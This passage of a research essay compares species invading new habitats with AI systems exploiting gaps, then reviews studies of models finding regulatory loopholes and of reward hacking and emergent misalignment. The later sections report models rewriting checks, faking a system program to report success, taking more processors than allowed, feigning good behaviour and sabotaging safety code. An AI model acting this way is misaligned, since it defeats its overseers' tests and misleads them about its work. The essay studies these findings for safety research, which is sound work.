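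Solar panels can attract mayflies and several other insects more than water does. Horváth and colleagues found in 2010 that panels polarise almost all the light they reflect at certain angles, compared with about 30 to 70 percent for water. The insects tried to lay eggs over the panels more often than over less polarising surfaces, including water. A preference for more polarised light had never harmed their ancestors, because no common natural surface polarised light more than water, so selection could not correct it. White grid lines across a panel made it at least ten times less attractive to the insects.

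The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was also following a cue that no longer went with the reward. Nobody would call the mayfly's behaviour an exploit, although the same mechanism made the toad's poison so effective. An evolved trait's effect in a new environment depends on whether the conditions that made it useful are still present.

Animals can sometimes escape an ecological trap by learning. Researchers in northern Australia fed captive quolls small dead toads containing a chemical that made the quolls feel sick. After release, these quolls were less likely to attack live toads and survived longer than untrained ones. Adult mayflies can't learn from their mistakes in this way because they live for a few days at most and never find out what happened to their eggs. Only selection on later generations can change where mayflies lay, and only if enough of the population still lays in water.

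Ecologists have no equivalent of the tens rule for traps. Most known cases involve populations that lasted long enough for somebody to notice the odd behaviour. If a newly introduced species falls into a trap and dies out in its first season, the failure goes unrecorded, so the missing records that make invasion look too easy also hide traps.

### What predicts success

The number of individuals people release is the most consistent predictor of whether a species establishes itself in a new environment. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, a meta-analysis, found that small groups usually fail and that the chance of success is already close to its maximum by about 100 individuals. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* (Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, 2020) found a strong effect in birds, using the same data as a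 2019 analysis that had reported none, and traced the earlier result to faulty statistics.

The formula for the chance of finding a bug gives a simple model of this, with animals in place of trials. If each animal independently has a 3 percent chance of founding a lasting line, a group of five succeeds 14 percent of the time and a group of 100 succeeds 95 percent of the time. Real success rates level off below 100 percent because some places can't support a species however many animals are released, as with parrots in Greenland. Either the five muskrats were lucky or more than five were released. According to *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common than believed*, the recorded number is often only the minimum released.

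Fast breeding also helps species invade new environments. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015) found that mammal species with more offspring did better at both establishing themselves and spreading. *Fast life history traits promote invasion success in amphibians and reptiles* (Allen, Street and Capellini, 2017) found the same for amphibians and reptiles with large and frequent clutches.

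Behaviour also matters, at least in birds. Wang and Liu compared the establishment rates of 247 species with the number of feeding innovations (new foods, or new ways of finding or handling food) that birdwatchers and researchers had reported for each since 1960. In their model, a species with an innovation score of zero established itself in 57 percent of introductions, and each extra point added 7 percentage points. The evidence for this effect ($t = 3.1$, the estimate divided by its standard error) was nearly as strong as for the number of founders ($t = 3.6$). New techniques ($t = 3.2$) seemed to matter a little more than new foods ($t = 2.5$). The study can't show that innovation caused the success, and the number of reports partly depends on how many people watch a species.

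The results for brain size are less consistent. *Smart Moves* found that amphibians and reptiles with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves in six of seven regions. The slope was 0.65 in North America and 0.28 in Europe and northern Asia. If these slopes are on the log-odds scale, as is usual for such models, each additional unit of relative brain size would multiply the odds of success by about 1.9 and 1.3, respectively. In Australasia, species with larger brains were less likely to succeed (slope −1.4), and in three of the other six regions the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Among parrots in the United States, *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no effect of brain size ($p = 0.341$); only the time since introduction mattered.

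Brain size may just be a poor measure of flexibility, and counting animals' innovations is more informative. In the 144 bird species for which Wang and Liu had data on both, brain size and innovation were essentially unrelated (correlation −0.046).

A species' success elsewhere also helps predict whether it will establish itself in a new place. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* reports that in Taiwan, foreign birds that had already invaded at least two countries had a 59 percent chance of establishing themselves, against 23 percent for the rest. Some of this difference could arise because popular cage birds escape in large numbers everywhere.

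### Where a trained model differs from a newcomer

The establishment rates can't be used to estimate how often an AI system would exploit a new environment. Many introductions fail because a handful of animals cannot find mates or a cold spring kills them all, whereas an AI system does not need a mate and its operator can run it again. Not every success involves an exploit either, since a sparrow that lives on crumbs in a foreign town, as it did at home, counts as established.

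The comparison also has to exclude the toads' speed, which evolved after they arrived and so corresponds to further training. The finished model is more like the first generation of toads, which were already poisonous when they arrived, or the mayfly over the road. The mayfly may be the better match where nobody scores the model's work after release, because the model then gets no signal that an old habit no longer works.

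Ecological fitting makes it reasonable to expect a trained system to reuse an exploit wherever it finds a familiar kind of loophole, but it gives much less reason to expect new exploits. The best evidence for new exploits comes from the innovative birds, but even they had to discover each new food or technique after they arrived, whereas a language model may already have read about a program's bugs.

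## How many exploitable gaps remain in nature and in human systems

An inventive bird gains from a new way of feeding only if its new home contains food that other animals have left. Similarly, an AI system that searches well can exploit only the gaps that remain, so how much it finds depends heavily on whether organisms and people have already taken the easy ones. For most gaps, nobody knows when they opened or how long they went unused, but people kept records in a few cases.

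### Citrate in the flasks

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve cultures of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, all from the same strain. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria double six or seven times before their food runs out. It also freezes samples every 500 generations, so researchers can revive a population's ancestors and rerun its evolution.

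The liquid in Lenski's flasks contains a small amount of glucose as food, and citrate to bind metals. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so at the concentrations given in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, 2016), the citrate contains about twelve times as much carbon as the glucose. *E. coli* can take in citrate when there is no oxygen, through a transport protein called CitT. But the flasks contain oxygen, and when oxygen is present the gene for CitT stays switched off, so the bacteria can't use most of the carbon in the liquid.

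Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that one population had begun to use the citrate by generation 31,500. Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli* quotes their estimate that each population had tested billions of mutations by then. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years that population was still the only one of the twelve to use the citrate.

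The bacteria might have needed one extremely rare mutation, or an ordinary one that was useful only after earlier changes. To find out which, Blount and his co-authors revived frozen samples and let them evolve again. None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells produced a citrate user. The formula for the chance of finding a bug turns that failure into an upper limit. If all $n$ trials miss, the chance $p$ of a hit on each one is probably below the value that solves

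$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 8.4 trillion trials, the limit is about 1 in 2.8 trillion. Later samples from the population produced citrate users more readily, so some change before about generation 20,000 must have made citrate use more likely to evolve.

That change probably involved acetate, which *E. coli* releases while it feeds on glucose. Some of the bacteria had adapted to eat the acetate. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, this seems to have altered their metabolism so that taking in citrate helped slightly, whereas it had harmed their ancestors. A rearrangement of DNA then switched on CitT in the presence of oxygen. The first citrate users were weak at using it, and rivals might have displaced them if those rivals had still been getting much better at using glucose, but by then such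 large improvements had become rare. By generation 33,000, the descendants of the first citrate users used citrate well enough to increase the population several-fold.

Other researchers obtained the same ability much faster. The first, Barry Hall, did it by accident in 1982 while trying to breed *E. coli* that could live on a substance called phenyl-arabinose. After two weeks his bacteria were multiplying, but they were eating the citrate in the liquid instead. Hall was judging success by growth, and the bacteria grew by a route he had not intended, which makes this a rare case of specification gaming by living cells.

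Van Hofwegen and colleagues then deliberately bred citrate users. In some flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, a trace of glucose or glycerol supported about six doublings, after which the cells went hungry for the rest of the week. The experiments yielded 46 independent citrate users, some within 12 generations. At the citrate concentration Lenski uses, his strain evolved citrate use in six of twelve flasks within nine weeks, although five of those six contained glycerol instead of glucose. Bacteria without the CitT gene never evolved citrate use.

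Van Hofwegen and colleagues conclude that the trait was rare in Lenski's flasks only because of the conditions there. Their own flasks took between 19 and 134 days, much less than Lenski's 15 years but longer than "twelve generations" suggests, since hungry cells hardly divide. The choice of strain also helped. Another laboratory strain, K-12, evolved the trait in 15 of 16 flasks at the lower citrate concentration, and *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* points out that K-12 needs one mutation fewer than Lenski's strain to use citrate efficiently.

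The most likely reason is that the two set-ups favoured different traits. Lenski's bacteria got fresh glucose every day, and whichever cells used it fastest took over. In the flasks where food was scarce, even a cell that was bad at using citrate had almost no competition. So the number of mutations a population has tried is a poor guide to whether it has searched for a particular gap. A resource can go unused for tens of thousands of generations because the first step towards using it gives less advantage than getting slightly better at something else.

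The case is weaker evidence about nature as a whole, because each flask held a single species. Many relatives of *E. coli* can use citrate in the presence of oxygen, and laboratories use this difference to tell them apart from *E. coli*. If Lenski had added a spoonful of soil, something in it would probably have eaten the citrate within days. The *E. coli* that evolved to use citrate are still not very good at it. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, grew citrate users for another 2,500 generations, some of them with citrate as the only food, and found that many cells were dying.

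### A food that is only decades old

Microbes everywhere have had the chance to evolve ways to feed on plastic, but only for a short time. Chemists in Britain invented PET, the polyester in drinks bottles and much clothing, in 1941. In 2016 Shosuke Yoshida and colleagues reported that they had collected 250 samples of sediment, soil, wastewater and sludge from a bottle-recycling site in Japan and found a bacterium in one of them that lives on PET. They named it *Ideonella sakaiensis*. It broke down a thin film of the plastic almost completely in six weeks. One enzyme, PETase, cuts PET's long chains into fragments, and another splits the fragments into two small molecules that the cell can use.

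The bacterium therefore began to use PET within 75 years of its invention, and probably much sooner after PET waste became common. Plants coat their leaves with cutin, a natural polyester held together by the same kind of chemical bond as PET, and microbes have long digested cutin with enzymes that closely resemble PETase, so the bacterium did not have to start from nothing. Engineers later took one of these enzymes from a compost heap, altered a few of its amino acids and reported in 2020 that it broke down 90 percent of a batch of PET in ten hours. An enzyme that evolved to rot leaves needed only a few changes to digest plastic this quickly, much as an insect may be able to eat a plant that its ancestors never met.

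Natural selection has not fully adapted the bacterium to digesting plastic. In 2018 Harry Austin and colleagues changed two of PETase's amino acids to match those in the leaf-digesting enzymes, which *improved* its performance on PET. The bacterium also digests soft film much better than bottles, whose molecules are packed in orderly crystals that are harder for an enzyme to reach. Polyethylene, the plastic in carrier bags, has a backbone of carbon atoms with none of the bonds that these enzymes cut, and most of it lies undigested in landfill.

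The age of a resource is a poor guide to whether it is still unexploited. One species could not use citrate, an ordinary food, but some microbe was soon using PET, which was new to the world. Exploitation depends more on whether some organism already has a trait that nearly works and whether a small improvement in that trait would help it survive or reproduce.

### Designs that small steps may not reach

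People who think large gaps remain in nature often cite photosynthesis. A good solar panel turns more than 20 percent of the energy in sunlight into electricity, while a crop typically stores about 1 percent or less of a year's sunlight in its tissues. In 2008 Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated that a plant could store at most 4.6 percent with the kind of photosynthesis found in wheat and rice, and 6 percent with the kind found in maize.

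This comparison favors solar panels, because plants store the energy they capture as fuel, while a panel's electricity is lost unless it is stored separately. In 2011 Robert Blankenship and colleagues compared photosynthesis with panels that use their electricity to split water and make hydrogen. The panels were still more efficient over a whole year, but photosynthesis came within a factor of two or three of them for short periods in ideal conditions.

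Some of the waste does look like poor design. Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, sometimes binds oxygen instead, and the plant then spends energy disposing of the result. Rubisco evolved when the air held very little oxygen, so this error did almost no harm at first. In 2019 Paul South and colleagues gave tobacco plants a shorter chemical route for the disposal, one that had not evolved in tobacco, and in field trials some of the plants grew over 40 percent more tissue.

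Other waste helps the plant compete with its neighbours. In full sun, its upper leaves absorb more light than they can use, which shades the neighbours but lowers the yield of the whole field. Selection favours this even though a farmer would prefer plants that shared the light. Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary optimality challenge allows for this difference between what people want and what leaves more offspring. South's tobacco also grew on a farm, which doesn't show whether it would outgrow weeds without a farmer's help. Photosynthesis is therefore good evidence that engineers can improve on nature's designs, but much weaker evidence that a rival organism could exploit the same inefficiencies.

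A mirror-image bacterium is a better candidate for such an opening. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of its handed molecules reversed. Natural selection could hardly produce one gradually, because a cell's parts have to fit together and a cell with only some of them reversed would not work. Nobody has made one or yet knows how to.

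Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned against making them in the journal *Science* in December 2024. They argued that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so many of the defences of people, animals and plants would probably fail against reversed ones. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror cell, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. A mirror bacterium could therefore infect a wide range of hosts and spread with little to stop it. Almost every living thing might be as defenceless against it as Guam's birds were against one kind of predator. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away and wanted nobody to make one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

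The usual objection is that a mirror bacterium might starve or grow too slowly to matter, because much of what an ordinary bacterium eats would have the wrong shape for it. Adamala and her co-authors had already answered that some simple nutrients are identical to their mirror images. Others accept the danger but object to the proposed restrictions. Ting Zhu, a chemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is a distant prospect and that restrictions should not cover research on the molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs.

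Mirror bacteria are one of the clearest examples of a design that evolution could not reach in small steps. Scientists infer that they would thrive from how immunity and digestion work, and testing this directly would require making the organism. The scientists took the inference seriously enough to give up part of their own research, which is some evidence in its favor. But nobody can say how large the gap is, because it is unclear how well mirror bacteria could find food they can use.

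### Flaws in software and cryptography

The software, contracts and laws that people depend on have existed for decades or centuries at most, and many change every year. Software flaws are the best counted, because security researchers enter the ones they find in a public catalogue. The entries for 2026 passed 100,000 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), more than double the previous year's figure (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert*). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

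Flaws often exist for years before anyone records them, so the surge in recorded flaws mostly reflects better searching. This goes against the LessWrong post's argument about well-examined software, since a better searcher found tens of thousands of flaws that earlier searchers had missed.

Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security arm, expect the surge in vulnerability counts to level off once AI has worked through the old code. The already-searched argument would then hold for that code, at least for searchers of about the same ability. But developers keep writing new code, and a stronger model might make the counts rise again.

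Ecologists have a way of estimating what a search has missed, which also works for bugs. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If one team finds $n_1$ flaws in a program, a second team working separately finds $n_2$, and $m$ flaws are on both lists, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two teams search the same program and find 100 and 80 flaws, with 20 in common. The estimated total is then 400, of which the teams have found 160. If only two were in common, the estimate would be 4,000. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the obvious ones, and two AI models with similar training may miss the same flaws, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

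Attackers have not kept up with the growing number of published software flaws. Talos found that the number of published flaws rose by 105 percent in a year, while new entries on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by only 37 percent. Microsoft's September release covered 975 flaws, of which attackers had used three, and October's covered 1,415, of which they had used one. VulnCheck found that attackers had used about 1 percent of the flaws that AI discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). These figures exclude undetected attacks.

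This is partly what the containment argument predicts, since attackers need only one way in and many flaws are useless to them. But the number of exploited flaws is still growing. Google counted 141 that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Its researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published patches and identify the flaws they fix. Attackers can then use those flaws against anyone who has not installed the patches.

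Cryptography is a harder test of the already-searched argument, because cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have been there all along. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

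The companies are withholding the methods and have not named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell how hard people had already searched those algorithms for weaknesses or whether the two laboratories found the same one. Either way, gaps remained in a field whose experts spend their careers looking for them. Anthropic's earlier *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes more modest results, an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and a better attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. This is roughly what one would expect if long scrutiny removes most gaps, though December's announcement shows that it doesn't remove all of them.

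### Loopholes in written rules

Regulations resemble training rewards because they set measurable conditions and thresholds that only partly express what the legislators wanted. Schneier predicted in 2021 that AI would find the gaps, and *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) tested the idea in simulation.

The study used 72 settings, each with a set of rules, a role to play and a way of scoring the outcome. Thirty-two historical settings used real regulations without the amendments that authorities later made to close loopholes. Twenty synthetic settings had invented rules with planted loopholes, and 20 fictional settings moved those same loopholes into imaginary worlds.

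The experiment ran in rounds:

1. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote several plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out the consequences and gave the plan a score. The first model never saw the list or how the actions worked.
3. The training algorithm turned the scores into rewards and adjusted the first model.
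4. Each successful loophole became a new ban, which went into the rules for the next round.

The reward for a plan was

$$R = \eta + q$$

where $q$, between 0 and 1, is the plan's rank within its group, and $\eta$ is 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it was valid but did not. A plan that broke one of the bans earned nothing. The model could therefore do well only by finding a route that the bans had missed.

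Liu and colleagues then measured recall, the share of removed amendments that matched a loophole the model had found. For comparison, they gave the same number of attempts to three methods that did not change the model's parameters.

| Share of known loopholes found | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Many plans at once, with no feedback | 54% | 44% | 61% |
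| Repeated prompting with the growing list of bans | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and mutating earlier plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules, and 91 percent of the strategies it found matched a real amendment, but its lead was small. If every historical setting had ten amendments to find, as the one on airline tickets did, the trained model found 196 out of 320. The untrained model found 172 just by writing many plans, so most of the ability was there before training. Four other open models trained the same way found between 46 and 52 percent.

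In the airline setting, the model earned a point for every dollar it saved on a journey. Its plan included booking a cheaper flight to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage so that no suitcase would continue to the final destination, and keeping the booking separate from any frequent-flyer account the airline could penalise. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments. The measure is generous, since a plan that mentions many tricks in passing gets credit for all of them.

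The model may also have reproduced some of the historical loopholes from its training data, since journalists, lawyers and the people who drafted the amendments had written about them. In a setting based on US drug patents, the model's discoveries followed the order of the real reforms: a 2003 law, a 2013 Supreme Court ruling and then proposals that Congress has still not passed. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that the search finds loopholes before legislators close them, but a model trained on text about the proposals could produce the same sequence. Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the methods also found between 51 and 61 percent of the loopholes planted in fictional settings, where memorized text would help less.

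Liu and colleagues also tested whether the skill would carry over from real rules to invented ones. They trained the model only on the historical settings, saved copies during training, and tested them on the synthetic and fictional settings. In both, the best copy beat the models trained directly on those settings by more than 15 percentage points.

That puts it at about 67 percent or higher, which suggests that practice on real rules taught something general about finding gaps. On the fictional rules, though, direct training had done worse than no training, and the guaranteed lead over the untrained model's 61 percent is only about 6 points. Picking the best of several copies by its test score also inflates the result.

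Liu and colleagues extended five of the historical runs from 10 rounds to 100 and found 65 distinct loopholes in the airline rules but only 12 in the salary cap of the NBA, the US basketball league. In most settings the best scores came early, while the list of loopholes kept growing. Many of the later loopholes used the same mechanism as earlier ones, reworded to comply with the latest ban. A count of loopholes therefore overstates how much there is to exploit, because ten variations on one trick may be worth less than the original. This rewording is also why banning tricks one at a time can go on indefinitely.

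Raising the scoring scheme's penalties up to 20-fold delayed the model's first discovery of a loophole but hardly changed how many it found.

All of this took place in a simulator, and nobody tried the plans on a real airline or in a real court. A language model judged the matches and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sample pairs. About 13 percent of the distinct strategies for the historical rules matched no known amendment. Some of these may be new loopholes, and others may be plans that would fail under legal scrutiny. Liu and colleagues say the results are evidence of a mechanism and do not measure economic damage.

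Most of the AI systems in these human cases were looking for flaws because somebody had told them to. Security researchers ask models to find bugs in code, and Anthropic and OpenAI were testing what their models could do to cryptography. These findings demonstrate the models' abilities but give almost no evidence of what they would do unasked.

The regulation study is only a partial exception. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but the scoring gave it no reason to respect the purpose of the rules, and training rewarded every new way around them. The model often refused when Liu and colleagues asked outright for weaknesses in the rules, but almost never when they asked for the highest score, even though its plans still used the loopholes. When later asked to judge the strategies that training had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative.

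## Whether cheating learned in training carries over to new tasks

The model in the regulation study got better at finding loopholes in invented rules after practising on real rules, but its task was always to write a plan that scored well under a set of rules. Other researchers have taught models to cheat on one kind of task, usually programming, and then tested them on tasks that look quite different.

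A model that learns to cheat in training could repeat the same tricks on new tasks wherever they still work. Or it might learn a broader habit of pursuing a high score by whatever means the new grader rewards. It could also become generally malicious and do harm even when that doesn't raise its score.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training language models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. A test can confirm this apparent general malice only if the misbehaviour would not also raise the model's score.

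### Learning from examples of cheating

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a model example answers and adjust its parameters to make it more likely to give similar ones. A model can learn to cheat this way without discovering an exploit itself.

Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, School of Reward Hacks, of more than a thousand examples of cheating on short, harmless tasks. Each task describes a grading method that is easy to exploit. For instance, a thank-you note might earn a point for every word like "grateful". The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a smaller version of it, and two sizes of the open model Qwen 3 on these examples. The models then cheated on new tasks, preferred less knowledgeable graders, and wrote themselves generous reward functions when given the chance. Some also became misaligned in ways that went beyond cheating, an effect called emergent misalignment.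 GPT-4.1 produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown, although its training examples contained nothing harmful.

Every task includes an explanation of how it will be marked, so a model trained on these examples learns to read the marking scheme and aim for it. This makes the model likely to pursue a high score, but real tasks seldom include such an explanation.

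A later experiment with GPT-4.1 used the same kind of explanation but varied how much harm the exploits did. The researchers had language models write 8,993 tasks that each explained how the reward worked and made clear that the exploit was unethical and forbidden. In one task, a drone surveying a warehouse after a fire earns a point for every hot spot in its images, and it carries a torch that it could use to create more. After fine-tuning on exploits that did only minor harm, the model's rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. After fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight, its rate of cheating on tasks where it had to evade oversight to cheat rose from 23 to 50 percent. The cheating therefore carried over to much worse acts than GPT-4.1 had practised. But all the tasks had a similar structure, so the experiment is weaker evidence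 on whether the model would recognise an opportunity to cheat in an unfamiliar form.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tests that more directly. The group wrote about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit between them, each with its own faulty checker. The easiest exploit requires only a particular string in a comment, while some others are hard for the best open models. The problem descriptions contain hints, presented as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types and tested them on the other 13.

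When the prompt told them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, one of OpenAI's open models, both found about 35 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, so what GPT-OSS carried over to new tasks was more a tendency to cheat than an ability to find exploits.

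Cheating can also spread between tasks that have no exploits in common. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and that training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Reused tricks can't explain this, since a method for rigging a test doesn't help a model flatter someone, but a general habit of pleasing whoever does the grading could.

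### When reinforcement learning rewards the cheating

Some models hardly ever cheat before reinforcement learning, so it has little cheating to strengthen. EleutherAI tried many versions of the training on smaller Qwen 3 models. Cheating grew very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits.

A few bad examples can be enough to start a model cheating, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* using an arithmetic game. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks the answer. Because the model can edit both files, it can also pass by changing the target or rewriting the check. The researchers can always tell whether the model solved the problem or cheated, because the arithmetic is easy to verify.

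Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and his co-authors then tried fine-tuning models before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2 percent) that passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, which had not cheated before, cheated on 96 percent of problems, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no cheating.

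They then gave the trained models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and let them see some of the tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated had risen from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4 to 41 percent for a sister model specialised in coding. More than a single trick had carried over, since Qwen2.5-7B had cheated in the arithmetic game by rewriting the check, whereas cheating on HumanEval meant copying expected answers into the program. Both tasks, however, reward a program for passing tests that the model can read. The models may also have become worse at solving problems honestly, because genuine performance in the arithmetic game fell as cheating became dominant.

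In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested for malice, which none of these arithmetic experiments did. They used coding tasks from the training of the company's Claude models. They started with a pretrained model and told it about a few exploits, such as making a test program stop early and report success. In one version of the experiment, they put this information in the prompt. In the other, they taught it through synthetic document fine-tuning, which means further training on made-up articles, papers and blog posts written as though the facts in them were common knowledge. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model whenever its code passed the tests, regardless of how.

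Around the time the model learned to cheat on coding tests, its behaviour got worse on unrelated evaluations. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In half of its answers to simple questions about its aims, it planned in its private reasoning to feign good behaviour. When MacDiarmid's team asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

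Three things reduced the broader misalignment: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to use the exploit. Inoculation prompting cut the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still cheated nearly all the time. Whether using the exploit broke a rule therefore mattered a great deal, and the exploit itself was not what made the model malicious.

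Outsiders could not check this directly, because Anthropic's model and tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. They made programming-contest problems vulnerable to three exploits. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat. When the information about the exploits came instead from training on some 70,000 made-up documents, only the Olmo models learned to cheat.

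The broader misalignment varied across runs and tests. The institute measured it as an average over six tests, and the worst runs with exploits in the prompt averaged between 4 and 6.4 percent. Two runs of the smaller Olmo model with documents averaged 10 and 12.8 percent. In the higher of these, the model scored 65 percent on one test and a combined total of about 12 percentage points on the other five. That one test casts the model as a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human colleague breaks the rules, and gives it the chance to invent a breach. Inventing one is serious misconduct, but a model that does so and behaves fairly well on the other tests hasn't become malicious in general. The control run, in which the same model trained without any exploits, had also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

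In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and put hints about two exploits in the prompt. Misalignment, averaged over ten measures, rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level in models that had not cheated, whereas the UK institute had seen no clear benefit from it.

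Jose and Stastny also asked why cheating and other misconduct go together. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then produced favorable descriptions of cheating and, in debate, arguments defending it. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. Part of this gap existed before reinforcement learning, mostly because of one test, but the gap remained when that test was excluded.

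A different set of documents said that cheating models judge actions by their consequences. This time, models that read the documents and then learned to cheat gave many more answers of that kind, which cheating alone had not caused. Jose and Stastny conclude that it is quite easy to train a model to form a new association but hard to remove an old one, and that ordinary pretraining text has already taught models to associate cheating with bad character. On this account, cheating doesn't produce emergent misalignment by itself, and the misalignment should be weaker in a model that never learned to associate cheating with bad character. They tested only one model, so nobody knows how far that prediction holds.

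### Tricks without malice

Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov (2026) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat by itself. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on a wide range of coding environments that rewarded cheating, without telling them in advance that exploits existed. Earlier experiments had used a handful of exploits that always worked, but these environments required many different ones, some of which depended on the details of the problem. GPT-OSS sometimes avoided the need for varied exploits. In one environment where the researchers thought they had blocked the easy routes, it replaced a basic system program with a fake that always reported success.

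Both models cheated more on tasks they had never seen, including School of Reward Hacks and a chess game against a strong opponent. In one new task, a model could take more computer processors than it was allowed. It cheated more on this task as training on the other tasks continued, and it found ways to cheat that the researchers had not expected.

But the models often tried the first exploit that came to mind and stopped. In a maze task, they could have found the scoring file but rarely looked for it. When they did look, they successfully gamed the score. Yudelson and Ivanov saw large gains on tasks that resembled training or had obvious scoring, and little gain elsewhere. They think a general drive for reward would have produced fairly even gains wherever there was reward to game, so they conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them.

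This resembles the resource tracking of insects that move to a new plant with a familiar chemical, although the occasional new exploit goes beyond resource tracking. A slight penalty for long answers during training may also have discouraged the models from exploring, which could partly explain their lack of persistence.

The trained models scored about zero on the six tests of broader misalignment that MacDiarmid's team had used. The one exception was a test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to cause emergent misalignment by reversing inoculation prompting. They told GPT-OSS that cheating was a sign of a broken and dangerous model, but kept rewarding the cheating. The model briefly cheated less and then returned to its old rate, and the warning never appeared in its reasoning. It still didn't become malicious, although supervised training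 on bad examples can make both GPT-OSS and Kimi misaligned.

### Measuring the pull of the grader

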